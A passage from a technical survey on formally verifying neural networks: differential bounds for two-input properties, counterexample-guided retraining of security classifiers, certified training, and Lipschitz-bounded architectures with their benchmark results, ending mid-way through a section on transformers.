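ReLU neurons can compute the maximum and minimum of two inputs, since max(s, t) = t + max(0, s − t) and min(s, t) = s − max(0, s − t). The second auxiliary network computes f(x′) − f(x). In the example that opened the previous section, the output falls from 0.2 at x = 0.2 to 0.1 at x = 0.3. With s = 0.3 and t = 0.2, the result is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, and the negative sign shows the violation.

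Boetius and Leue's own version, for outputs that never increase, gives x and x′ separate values in every coordinate, so it repeats the error in their formula for monotonicity. Making x and x′ share every coordinate except the one being tested corrects this and reduces the number of inputs from 2m to m + 1.

For a bound on output change, the first auxiliary network takes an input x and a shift of at most ε in each coordinate. It adds the two and moves the result back into the domain if it falls outside. The format also covers Lipschitz bounds, robustness with an option to abstain, and a type of fairness. Until recently, VNN-LIB, the standard file format for verification problems, could not express a property that applies the same network more than once. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a new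 version of VNN-LIB that removes this and other limits.

In theory, the second input makes little difference to how hard the check is. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, shows that checking monotonicity in ReLU networks is co-NP-complete, which was already known from research on rules extracted from networks. Checking that the outputs stay within given limits over a box of inputs, as in local robustness, is also co-NP-complete. In a co-NP problem, a counterexample is quick to check once found. The co-NP-complete problems are the hardest of these, and all known methods take exponential time in the worst case.

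The two problems fall in the same class because a statement about all x and x′ is still a statement about every possible list of numbers, with x and x′ joined into one longer list. Searching for a backdoor, by contrast, combines "there is" with "for all", because it means determining whether there is a trigger that changes the network's behaviour for all inputs. Wurm proves that when the trigger's values come from a finite set, this problem is one level higher in the standard hierarchy of difficulty.

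But this classification is coarse, because it ignores any difference that a polynomial can account for. If k neurons in a network can switch, doubling the network raises the number of combinations from 2ᵏ to 2²ᵏ. For k = 20, the number rises from about a million to about a trillion.

### Bounding the difference between two runs

Suppose two inputs to the small network above differ by at most 0.1 in each coordinate. Their outputs then differ by at most 0.2. If the verifier bounds the two copies of the network independently, it finds that each output lies between 0 and 2.5, and can conclude only that the outputs differ by at most 2.5. It can still require the inputs to be close in the last step of the calculation, but by then its bounds on the hidden neurons are already too wide.

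Separate error variables cause a further loss of precision. Even if both copies receive the same input, the second hidden neuron adds 0.25c to one output and 0.25c′ to the other. Subtracting the two gives a range from −0.5 to 0.5, although the true difference is zero.

The remedy is to follow the difference itself from layer to layer, alongside the two copies. Let d₁ and d₂ be the differences between the inputs. The first neuron's output changes by d₁ + d₂, and the second neuron's input changes by d = d₁ − d₂, which lies between −0.2 and 0.2. A ReLU can shrink a difference but can't enlarge or reverse it. So the second neuron's output changes by an amount between 0 and d, which always lies between 0.5d − 0.1 and 0.5d + 0.1. The change in the network's output is therefore at most

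d₁ + d₂ + 0.5(d₁ − d₂) + 0.1 = 1.5d₁ + 0.5d₂ + 0.1,

which cannot exceed 0.3. This is much closer to the true value of 0.2 than the 2.5 from independent copies.

Differential zonotopes apply this idea to networks with many neurons. Researchers first used them to check whether two networks give equivalent results for the same input. Athavale and colleagues (2026) adapt them to one network and two nearby inputs, which requires a new way to represent the pair.

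Take a single input between 0 and 1, with ε = 0.1. If both inputs equal 0.5 + 0.5a, they are always identical, and a proof would miss every other pair. If each has its own variable, they can be as much as 1 apart. A third possibility is to make the second input equal to the first plus a shift. But it can then range from −0.1 to 1.1, and the verifier may report violations outside the domain. Athavale and colleagues instead combine one shared variable with two private ones:

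x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b

x′ = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c.

Each input ranges exactly from 0 to 1, and their difference, 0.05(b − c), never exceeds 0.1 in absolute value. The researchers used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that every permitted pair can also be written this way. For instance, a = −1, b = −1 and c = 1 give the pair 0 and 0.1.

A verifier that cut the domain at 0.5 and checked each half separately would miss the pair 0.49 and 0.51. Athavale and colleagues instead split the range of a variable, *a*. Halving that range produces two parts, from 0 to 0.55 and from 0.45 to 1, which overlap enough that every permitted pair lies entirely within at least one of them.

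At the output, the verifier has to rule out the two copies confidently predicting different labels. A confidence above τ requires the winning logit to exceed every other logit by more than ln(τ/(1 − τ)). For each pair of different classes, the verifier uses linear programming to test whether the first copy could have such a lead for one class while the second copy has it for the other. With more than two classes, a lead of this size doesn't guarantee a confidence above τ, so the test can raise false alarms, but it can't produce a false proof.

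Fukuda and colleagues improve the splitting step instead. Their tool, SABRE, splits on whether a neuron's input is larger in the first run or the second. In the small network, the output change is at most d₁ + d₂ + d = 2d₁ when d is positive, and at most d₁ + d₂ when d is negative. Neither bound can exceed 0.2, so a single split gives the exact answer. Splitting on whether the neuron is on or off in each run would create up to four cases.

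Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Tool for Neural Network Global Robustness Certification and Training*, had already used this kind of split in their tool, GROCET. SABRE adds a quick estimate of which split will tighten the final bound most. On 817 problems involving ACAS Xu and image classifiers, it solved more problems, and faster, than methods that split individual neurons. SABRE still can't prove every true property, however many splits it makes, because some imprecision remains when d is positive, since the neuron's output can then change by any amount from 0 to d.

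### How large a network can be

Athavale and colleagues tested their 2026 tool, TwoSafe, on four networks, with a two-hour limit for each proof. The properties are the asymmetric version of confidence-based robustness, in which one of the inputs must have a confidence above τ, and the symmetric version, in which both must. The table shows some of the results.

| Network | Inputs | ReLU neurons | ε | τ | Asymmetric property | Symmetric property |
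|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school records | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | Proved in 1.5 s | Proved in 2.0 s |
| Particle classifier | 16 | 2 layers of 40 | 0.001 | 0.8 | Timed out | Proved in 58 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 6 layers of 50 | 0.001 | 0.6 | Timed out | Proved in 6,914 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 6 layers of 50 | 0.001 | 0.99 | Proved in 182 s | Proved in 146 s |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | Proved in 1.4 s | Proved in 11 s |
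| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.6 | Out of memory | Counterexample in 11 s |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.9 | Timed out | Proved in 11 s |

The tool from the 2024 paper had been tested on networks with at most 15 ReLU neurons. On the three larger networks here, it timed out, ran out of memory or reported false counterexamples. Part of the problem was its softmax approximation, which could be wrong by up to 0.40 with five classes.

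The number of neurons is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. TwoSafe needed no splits for any of its proofs on the activity-recognition network, which has 500 neurons, but it needed 168,798 for the proof at τ = 0.6 on the ACAS Xu network, which has 300. The ACAS Xu network has more layers through which approximation errors can build up. The activity-recognition network was also trained with a penalty on large weights, which made verification easier.

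These proofs have limited scope. For the activity-recognition network, the largest ε for which the property is proved is only 1/200 of each sensor's range. The ACAS Xu proofs restrict three of the five inputs to narrow ranges, apparently those of property 2. They may apply to no inputs, because the researchers know of none in those ranges that reaches the required confidence.

GROCET can handle much larger networks than TwoSafe. Wang and colleagues applied it to MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers with between 1,400 and more than 10,000 hidden neurons. But GROCET has an easier task than TwoSafe, which has to prove or disprove a specific property. GROCET calculates an upper limit on how much an output can change, and it can stop at any time and report the best limit so far. Every network has such a limit, though it may be too high to be useful.

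Local verification is attempted on larger networks than global verification. The benchmarks in the 2026 verification competition include vision transformers and VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 layers of weights, though the tools may not be able to solve them. A typical problem concerns one image and one value of ε. Ladner and colleagues allow at most six hours for all the problems in a benchmark, for example 100 problems of 3.6 minutes each. TwoSafe took almost a third of those six hours to prove a single property of one fairly small ACAS Xu network at τ = 0.6.

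Ladner and colleagues also point out that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers when they run a network. This weakness affects both local and global proofs. An input very close to the limit of a property can satisfy it in exact arithmetic but violate it in practice, or the other way round. Proving a property with some margin is therefore safer.

### Retraining on counterexamples

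A counterexample is useful for repairing a model as well as for rejecting it. Chen and colleagues built this into the training of their security classifiers. They consider five properties, several of which concern low-cost features, meaning features that an attacker can change with little effort or money:

- Monotonicity applies to several chosen features, upwards for some and downwards for others.
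- Stability limits how much any change to a low-cost feature can alter the score.
- Under the high-confidence property, changing a low-cost feature can't reverse a malicious rating made with at least 98% confidence.
- Redundancy sorts the low-cost features into groups and requires an attacker to change features in at least two groups to reverse such a rating.
- The small-neighbourhood property limits the change in the score to cε when no feature changes by more than ε standard deviations.

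Their classifier is a set of rules, not a neural network. In the cryptojacking example, one rule adds −1.99 to the score if a web page doesn't use WebAssembly, a technology for running code quickly, and has at most one web worker, a type of background process. The classifier adds up the values of the rules that apply and rates the page malicious if the total is zero or more. Since the rules compare features with fixed thresholds, the inputs fall into a finite number of groups, and the same rules apply to every input in a group. A solver for integer programming, a form of optimisation with whole-number variables, can therefore check each property exactly.

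Mining cryptocurrency often requires several web workers, so Chen and colleagues require that more workers never make a page look less suspicious. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The verifier finds two pages that violate the property. Both use WebAssembly, but the page with one worker gets a higher score than the page with three.
2. The program expresses the two scores in terms of the rules' adjustable values, here R₁ for the first page and R₂ for the second, and adds the constraint R₁ ≤ R₂.
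3. It trains the classifier for one pass through the data under this constraint. Gradient descent can't work with abrupt thresholds, so the program smooths them during training and restores them afterwards.
4. The verifier checks the new classifier, and in this example finds no more violations.

The constraint applies to every pair of pages that trigger the same two sets of rules, so one counterexample can correct many violations. The program keeps all the constraints from earlier rounds. Once the classifier satisfies the properties, the program adds another decision tree to make it more accurate, then repeats the repair. The process can fail if the constraints contradict one another, but any classifier it returns has passed verification.

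The table compares three models that detect spam accounts on Twitter. The first is a standard model made of decision trees. The second is a neural network that Chen and colleagues trained with DL2 on local versions of the five properties, using PGD to search for violations.

| Model | Spam accounts detected | Genuine accounts flagged | Result for the five properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard decision trees | 87.0% | 2.3% | Violates all five |
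| Neural network, local training | 83.8% | 3.0% | Violates four, one unknown |
| Rules with verified repair | 81.6% | 2.4% | All five proved |

Satisfying all five properties hardly affects false alarms, but it raises the share of spam accounts that the classifier misses from 13.0% to 18.4%. Training the standard model takes about a minute, whereas the median training time for the verified models on this dataset was 29 hours.

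Chen and colleagues also used DL2 to train a separate neural network on each property. In four of the five networks, an attack found violations of the property that the network had been trained to satisfy. It found none in the network trained for stability, but that doesn't prove that the property holds. The comparison favours the rules, because no comparable verifier guided the neural networks' training. Still, it shows that searching for violations near the training data was not enough to establish these properties globally.

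Some of the five properties are weaker than they sound. For low-cost features in the Twitter data, the stability property allows the score to change by up to 8. If the classifier converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic formula, a score of 4 means 98% confidence that an account is malicious, and −4 means 98% confidence that it is benign. Changing a single low-cost feature could therefore reverse a confident answer without violating stability. The high-confidence property prevents this for malicious accounts. Redundancy implies the high-confidence property, since changing one feature affects only one group.

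The high-confidence property is still valuable because it lets a model use low-cost features instead of ignoring them. On a larger dataset of links posted on Twitter, a tree model without these features detected only 79.9% of spam links. The model with the high-confidence property detected 97.6%, with false alarms on 5.4% of genuine links. The standard model detected 99.0%, with false alarms on 1.5%.

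### Training on the bounds themselves

Correcting one counterexample at a time works less well for neural networks. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* that such training may remove every counterexample a search can find and still leave the verifier's bounds too loose for an efficient proof. They therefore train the network to tighten the bounds directly, using gradient descent, which works because the bounds are computed with differentiable operations.

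Their application is a controller that must bring a system, such as a small drone, to a stable resting state. Along with the controller, they train a second network V, called a Lyapunov function, which behaves like a measure of energy. It is zero at the resting state and positive everywhere else. For every state x in a box B, the property to prove is

if V(x) < ρ, then V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x′ is in B,

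where x′ is the state one time step later, and ρ and κ are positive constants. If this holds, every path that starts in B with V below ρ leads to the resting state, because V shrinks by at least a fixed fraction at each step. The proof considers only one step at a time but covers an unlimited period, provided that the equations describing the system are correct. By contrast, Kessler and colleagues' calculation for the gliding drone covered only 20 seconds.

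A bound over the whole of B would be far too loose, so Shi and colleagues divide B into smaller boxes and use these as the training data. For each box, the loss combines the verifier's upper bound on the violation with the worst violation that PGD finds. After each pass through the data, the program takes every box where the bound still allows a violation and halves it along the input where splitting reduces the loss most, so difficult parts of B get more, smaller boxes. The final verification starts from the same boxes, which saves time.

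The property holds trivially if V is so large that almost no state has a value below ρ. Shi and colleagues therefore add a loss term that favours a large region where V is below ρ. They compared their method with the best earlier one, which trains on counterexamples, for a drone that flies in a vertical plane. When the controller could observe the drone's full state, verification time fell from 1.1 hours to 49 seconds, and the proof covered a region 16 times as large. When the controller had to estimate the state from measurements, the time fell from 8.9 hours to 0.8 hours, and the region was 164 times as large.

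ART, a method from 2020, also refines a verifier's approximations during training. It guarantees that the network satisfies the property if a measure called the correctness loss reaches zero. Chen and colleagues say that the loss never reached zero in ART's experiments. This claim should be treated with caution, because it comes from a competitor and the ART paper's title includes the phrase "provably correct neural networks". Even if the loss stayed above zero, the property could still hold, because a loose bound can be positive where there is no violation. Shi and colleagues' method can also leave some boxes unproved when training ends, and the final verifier then has to split them further to determine whether the property holds there.

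Wang and colleagues use GROCET's limit on output change as a penalty in training. For inputs that differ by at most ε in each coordinate, GROCET calculates a lower and an upper limit on the change in the output. The training loss is

(average data loss) + λ · (upper limit − lower limit).

For the small network above, with ε = 0.1, the limits are −0.3 and 0.3, so the penalty is 0.6λ. The penalty depends only on the weights and ε, not on any training example, so computing it takes the same amount of work however many examples the program processes at once.

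In preliminary experiments on MNIST, this penalty gave higher accuracy than an ordinary penalty on large weights, with similar limits on output change. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the certified output change by a factor of more than ten, but test accuracy fell even though training accuracy rose, which Wang and colleagues suspect was due to overfitting. GROCET's calculation ignores the boundaries of the input domain, so its limits hold for all real inputs but can be looser than necessary when the domain is small.

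## Networks with a built-in global Lipschitz bound

GROCET bounds the change in a network's output by following two inputs through every neuron. Another method needs much less computation: it bounds the Lipschitz constant of each layer and multiplies the bounds. The product is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant over all real inputs, so it holds on any input domain. Engineers can also design the layers so that the product never exceeds a chosen value, whatever the weights. It is hard to keep the bound small without making the network too simple for its task.

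### Multiplying the layers' constants

Suppose a network applies a function h and then a function g, with Lipschitz constants b and a. For any two inputs x and x′,

‖g(h(x)) − g(h(x′))‖ ≤ a·‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ ab·‖x − x′‖.

The combined function therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most ab, and the same argument extends to any number of layers. Distances in this section are Euclidean (the square root of the sum of squared differences) unless stated otherwise, so an ε-ball is round. With this distance, a linear layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector, which is the matrix's largest singular value. ReLU never increases the distance between two points, so its constant is 1.

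The product can be too high. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, show this with a network that computes the absolute value:

|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

The first layer maps x to the pair (x, −x), which stretches distances by √2. The second layer adds two numbers, which can stretch distances by up to √2. The product of these factors is 2, but the network's true Lipschitz constant is 1. The product is larger because it allows for both neurons being active at once, which never happens.

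For the small network from the previous section, the product is exact. That network computes

f(x) = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂),

and its two layers also have constants of √2. When x₁ is greater than |x₂|, both neurons are on and the output is 2x₁, so the true constant is 2 as well. Where only one neuron is on, the local constant is √2. Where x₁ is less than −|x₂|, neither is on and the local constant is 0. Within 0.7 of the point (−1, 0), for instance, the output doesn't change at all, but a guarantee based on the global bound still has to allow for a change of 2 per unit of distance.

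Tighter bounds exist but take more computation. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, note that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for ordinary layered networks. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) gives a bound that is provably tighter than the product bound, but training with it takes a lot of computation when the network is very deep or has many classes.

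### From a lead in the scores to a guaranteed distance

Let M be the winning logit's lead over the runner-up at an input x, and let L bound the Lipschitz constant of the whole list of logits. Moving the input by a distance r moves the list by at most Lr. The most damaging move lowers the winner and raises a rival equally, which changes their difference by √2·Lr. The label therefore stays the same at every input closer to x than

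M / (√2·L).

A large lead is little evidence of robustness without a bound on L. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these networks, compares two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinary network had a lead of 10.2 but lost it within a distance of about 0.07 from the photograph. A network with L = 1 had a guaranteed radius of about 0.24, which requires a lead of only 0.34.

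Multiplying all the logits by 100 multiplies M and L equally, so the radius, unlike softmax confidence, stays the same.

### A network that abstains

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson's abstaining classifier builds this calculation into the network. Leino and colleagues give each logit yᵢ its own bound Kᵢ. If class j has the highest logit, the network computes a score for the abstention class ⊥,

y⊥ = the largest value of yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)·ε among the other classes i,

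and abstains unless yⱼ is greater than y⊥.

If the logits are 2.0 and 0.5 and both Lipschitz constants equal 1, then within a distance ε the first logit can fall to 2.0 − ε and the second can rise to 0.5 + ε. The network adds both changes to the second logit, so y⊥ = 0.5 + 2ε. With ε = 0.5, y⊥ is 1.5 and the network predicts the first class. With ε = 0.8, y⊥ is 2.1, which exceeds the first logit, so the network abstains. For every ε below 0.75, it predicts the first class, and the original classifier's label is provably constant throughout the ball of radius ε.

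The bounds Kᵢ are global because they depend on the weights and not on the input, and the separation between classes is global too. If the network uses ε = 0.5, no two inputs at most 1 apart can get different labels. This follows from the halfway-point argument in the section on which properties to require everywhere, without a search of the domain. But whether the lead is large enough to avoid abstaining and whether the answer is right both depend on the input. If the network misclassifies a handwritten 7 as a 1 with logits of 2.0 and 0.5, it certifies the 1 as it would a correct answer with the same logits. Brau and colleagues note that certifying correctness would require knowing the true label when the network is in use.

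Training uses an ordinary loss, with ⊥ as an extra class that is never the right answer. Avoiding the penalty requires larger leads relative to the Lipschitz constants, so training discourages unnecessary steepness. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for ε = 36/255, or about 0.14. Verified-robust accuracy is again the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certificate.

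| Method | Accuracy | Verified-robust accuracy | Training time per epoch | Time to certify the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.7% | 0.0% | 1.8 s | – |
| Abstaining network, global bound | 77.0% | 58.4% | 6.9 s | 0.4 s |
| BCP, local Lipschitz bounds | 65.7% | 51.3% | 47.5 s | 5.8 s |
| KW, bounds from a relaxed verifier | 60.1% | 50.9% | 516.8 s | 2,515.6 s |
| Randomized smoothing | 74.1% | 64.2% | – | 36,845.5 s |

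Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes a majority vote of the classifier's predictions. Its verified-robust accuracy is higher, but certifying the test set took more than ten hours, and each certificate holds only with high probability because the vote share has to be estimated from samples. Smoothing also gives a kind of global Lipschitz bound. Brau and colleagues explain that, for any original classifier, a standard transformation of the exact vote share has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

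The global bound did better than BCP's local ones, even though a local constant can never exceed the global one. Leino and colleagues' theorem, mentioned earlier, shows that using a global bound need not be a disadvantage. Consider two points, 0 and 1, with different labels, and a classifier that labels each input by the sign of a score. The score is −1 up to 0.499, rises linearly to 1 at 0.501, and stays there. It is constant within 0.4 of each point, so a local bound certifies a radius of 0.4. The global constant is 1,000, which certifies a radius of only 0.001. But g(x) = x − 0.5 assigns the same labels with a global constant of 1, which certifies every radius below 0.5 at both points.

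The general proof works the same way. If local bounds certify a radius of ε at every point in a finite set, points with different labels must be more than 2ε apart. The proof divides the space according to which point is nearest and defines g to grow in proportion to the distance from the boundary between differently labelled points, so g is equally steep everywhere.

The proof builds g from points whose labels are already known, so it does not guarantee that gradient descent will find g. The product of the layers' constants may overestimate the steepness of the function it does find. A function like g may also do badly on new inputs.

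To see how far their trained networks fell short of this ideal, Leino and colleagues searched for pairs of inputs with the steepest change between them. On CIFAR-10, the global bound was 15.8 and the steepest change they found was 11.0, so the bound was at most 44% too high. Within the balls around test images, the steepest change averaged 3.7. If the true global constant were 11.0, using it in place of the bound would raise verified-robust accuracy from 58% to about 64%.

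### The objection that the bound limits what a network can learn

Huster and colleagues argued in 2018 that looseness like that in the |x| example would limit such networks, because a ReLU network with a small product of constants cannot represent good functions that do exist. They constructed one such function and calculated that for 95% of MNIST images the nearest image with a different label is at least 4.06 away, which would allow a certified radius of about 2.

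They measure how much a function bends along a straight line by adding up the absolute changes in its slope and the absolute values of its slopes at the two far ends. For |x|, the slope changes by 2 and the end slopes contribute 1 each, so the total is 4. They prove that the total can't exceed 2k for a ReLU network whose layers have Lipschitz constants that multiply to k. Computing |x| therefore needs a product of at least 2. A zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 and ten turns has a total of 22, so it needs a product of at least 11, although its Lipschitz constant is 1.

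The proof applies to the maximum norm. Huster and colleagues extend it to the Euclidean norm by assuming that a matrix's Euclidean constant never exceeds its maximum-norm constant, but this is false for the first layer of their own |x| network, which has a Euclidean constant of √2 and a maximum-norm constant of 1. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, prove that under the Euclidean norm a network must be linear if every layer has a constant of at most 1, the activations are of the ReLU type, and the output has a slope of exactly 1 almost everywhere. A ReLU neuron that is off passes on no signal, so the slope can stay at 1 only if every neuron that affects the output is always on, which makes the network linear.

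Huster and colleagues also trained two-layer networks on MNIST with a penalty on the product. Larger penalties reduced accuracy and eventually stopped enlarging the certified radius, and adding layers helped little. The certificates were about as weak on training images as on new ones, which suggests that the networks were too limited rather than overfitted.

Changing the activation removes the obstacle. Anil and colleagues use MaxMin, which groups neurons into pairs and outputs the larger value of each pair followed by the smaller. Sorting never increases distances, and unlike ReLU it discards nothing. The network can then compute |x| in three steps:

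x → (x/√2, −x/√2) → (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2) → |x|.

Every step has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the product is also 1. Anil and colleagues prove that networks with sorting activations can approximate any function with one output and a Lipschitz constant of 1 as closely as desired. According to Brau and colleagues, the proof is for the maximum norm and doesn't carry over directly to the Euclidean norm. *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (2019) adds that nobody had shown that a fixed number of layers is enough. Sorting activations also help build monotone networks, as in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (2023).

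Even ReLU works if the layer adds its input to its output. For example, x − 2·max(0, x) equals −|x|, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that networks made of such layers can also approximate every function with one output and a Lipschitz constant of 1.

Leino and colleagues address Huster and colleagues' concern about loose bounds with practical results. Their abstaining networks, which use MaxMin, reached a verified-robust accuracy of 62.8% on MNIST for ε = 1.58, compared with 47.9% for the best earlier deterministic method. The steepest change they found was 83% of the bound on MNIST and 47% on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, so the bound was fairly tight on MNIST but still loose on the harder task.

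### Keeping every layer's constant at 1

The method that needs the least computation estimates each matrix's largest singular value and divides the matrix by it. Power iteration finds this value by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and its transpose, which gradually turns the vector towards the direction that the matrix stretches most. If a matrix stretches one direction by 2 and the perpendicular direction by 1, a vector that starts midway between them gives successive estimates of 1.58, 1.96 and 1.997. Each round takes little more computation than running the layer. Leino and colleagues do only a few rounds per training step, then run the iteration until it converges once training ends.

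These estimates approach the true value from below. Stopping at 1.58 would inflate every certified radius by 26% and make some certificates false. Brau and colleagues therefore recommend Gram iteration, which multiplies the matrix by itself and approaches the true value from above. For the same matrix, it gives 2.24, 2.03 and 2.001. Each round takes more computation because it multiplies whole matrices.

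Dividing a matrix by its largest singular value also scales down the smaller ones. In the example, the matrix then has singular values of 1 and 0.5, and a signal that travelled along the weaker direction through ten such layers would shrink about a thousandfold. Orthogonal matrices avoid this because all their singular values are 1, so they rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length.

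Anil and colleagues make matrices orthogonal with Björck orthonormalization. In the simplest version, each round replaces every singular value s with s(3 − s²)/2, so 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.975 and 0.999. About 15 rounds give a close approximation, but running that many at every training step is too slow for wide layers. They therefore use two or three rounds during training and 15 or more at the end. The finished network stores the orthogonal matrices, so it runs at normal speed.

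Convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, are harder to make orthogonal. Several methods convert the image to frequencies with a Fourier transform, apply an orthogonal matrix at each frequency, and convert the result back. Each layer has to perform these transforms even after training, and the complex numbers take more memory.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) avoid convolutions in *LipNeXt*. They prove that a convolution acting separately on each channel of an image, with circular boundaries, preserves all distances only if it has a single non-zero weight of 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the image and possibly reverse its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one pixel and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Its activation takes the absolute value of some channels, the function that caused the trouble for ReLU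 networks.

An ordinary gradient step would make an orthogonal matrix slightly non-orthogonal, so LipNeXt instead updates each matrix by multiplying it by a small rotation. It approximates the rotation with the first few terms of a series, which adds at most five matrix multiplications per update. With the shortest version of the series, a rotation by 0.03 radians in a plane lengthens vectors by about one part in ten million. Ten thousand such errors in the same direction would add up to 0.1%, so LipNeXt resets each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the data. On ImageNet, a LipNeXt network with a billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per pass on eight H100 processors. BRONet, which uses Fourier transforms, took 10.5 minutes with 86 million parameters.

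### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Better layers and tighter bounds bring the calculated constant closer to the true one. They can't help if the true constant has to be large. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that it does have to be large when a network has too few parameters for its data. For n training examples with d input dimensions and p parameters, they show that, with high probability,

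Lip(f) ≥ roughly √(nd/p)

for every network of that size that fits the data closely enough. Fitting n examples usually takes about n parameters, but fitting them with a Lipschitz constant that doesn't grow takes about nd. Reducing the number of parameters tenfold raises the lower bound by a factor of 3.2.

The proof begins with one fixed function and random labels of 1 and −1. Many high-dimensional distributions satisfy a condition called isoperimetry, which makes any function with a small Lipschitz constant L nearly constant over most of the data. The chance that the fixed function matches all n random labels is then at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly eᵖ noticeably different functions, so unless p is at least about nd/L², probably none of them fits the labels.

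The result assumes that the labels are partly random and that the network fits them more closely than the true pattern alone would allow. If training stops before the network fits the noise, the bound may not apply. Bubeck and Sellke connect this to Rice and colleagues' finding that early stopping improves robustness.

Their estimates for real data are, in their own words, highly speculative. They guess that MNIST images vary along 15 to 150 effective dimensions instead of 784, which gives an estimate of 1 to 10 million parameters. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, networks became robust with between 200,000 and 3 million. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of the time had 100 million to 1 billion. LipNeXt's largest network has 2 billion, which is still below the estimated range.

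Later work generalizes the law, sometimes with a weaker bound. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) covers any distribution on a bounded region, but its lower bound is about √(n/p), without the factor of d that makes the original bound so demanding. *Does Order Matter* cites an extension of the law from squared error to common classification losses.

### Verified-robust accuracy in 2026

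LipNeXt outperformed earlier Lipschitz-bounded networks on nearly every standard test. The table shows some of its best results. For the two CIFAR datasets, Hu and colleagues added images generated by a diffusion model to the training data.

| Dataset | Parameters | ε | Accuracy | Verified-robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
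| CIFAR-100 | 512 million | 36/255 | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | 36/255 | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

In 2021, Leino and colleagues reached a verified-robust accuracy of 58.4% on CIFAR-10 and 22.4% on Tiny-ImageNet for ε = 36/255. LipNeXt reached 73.2% on CIFAR-10 without the artificial images, so the architecture doesn't account for all of the progress on that dataset. Without those images, quadrupling the network's size raised verified-robust accuracy at 36/255 but lowered it from 45.9% to 43.3% at 108/255. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to robust overfitting. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which doubling the training set added about 5% to verified-robust accuracy. At that rate, each further gain of the same size would require doubling the training set again.

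The radii are small. Changing each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image by one brightness step, 1/255, moves the image by 0.22, which is outside the ball of radius 36/255 (about 0.14). The ball of radius 108/255 allows one step in every value but not two. The robust overfitting experiments described earlier used the maximum norm with ε = 8/255, which allows eight steps in every value, so their percentages are not comparable with these.

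The method also works for tasks with many outputs. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) applies it to networks that label every pixel in a street scene. Each pixel has its own certified radius, but an attacker must change all the chosen pixels' labels with a single perturbation of length ε. Because the required changes affect separate outputs, their squares add up. If the smallest radii are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and ε is 0.25, the attacker can change at most two pixels' labels, because 0.01 + 0.04 is below ε² = 0.0625 and adding 0.09 would exceed it. Sorting the radii therefore gives a guaranteed minimum for the share of correctly labelled pixels. Certifying an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels took less than a tenth of a second, and the method was about 600 times faster than randomized smoothing.

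All these certificates depend on software calculating the bound correctly. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) presents a certifier based on Leino and colleagues' design, with a computer-checked proof that its calculations are correct. Brau and colleagues report that this work exposed serious flaws in the original abstaining network's code. In one demonstration, the code certified a model as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at ε = 1.58, even though adversarial examples existed within that distance.

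The proof left some rounding problems unsolved. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) provides a check that accounts for rounding in both the network and the certifier. The check lowers verified-robust accuracy only slightly on every dataset tested except CIFAR-10. LipNeXt's training uses low-precision arithmetic and approximate rotations, so anyone relying on its certificates should recalculate the constants of the finished network.

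### Transformers

Standard transformers have no global Lipschitz constant on an unbounded domain. Their central operation, self-attention, replaces each item in a sequence with a weighted average of all the items. In the simplest case each item is a single number, and the weight that item xᵢ gives to item xⱼ is proportional to e^(xᵢxⱼ). Take the sequence (t, r, −r) with t = 0. The first item gives all three items equal weight, so its output is 0. If t rises slightly, weight moves from −r to r, and the output changes at a rate of

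(1 + 2r²) / 3.

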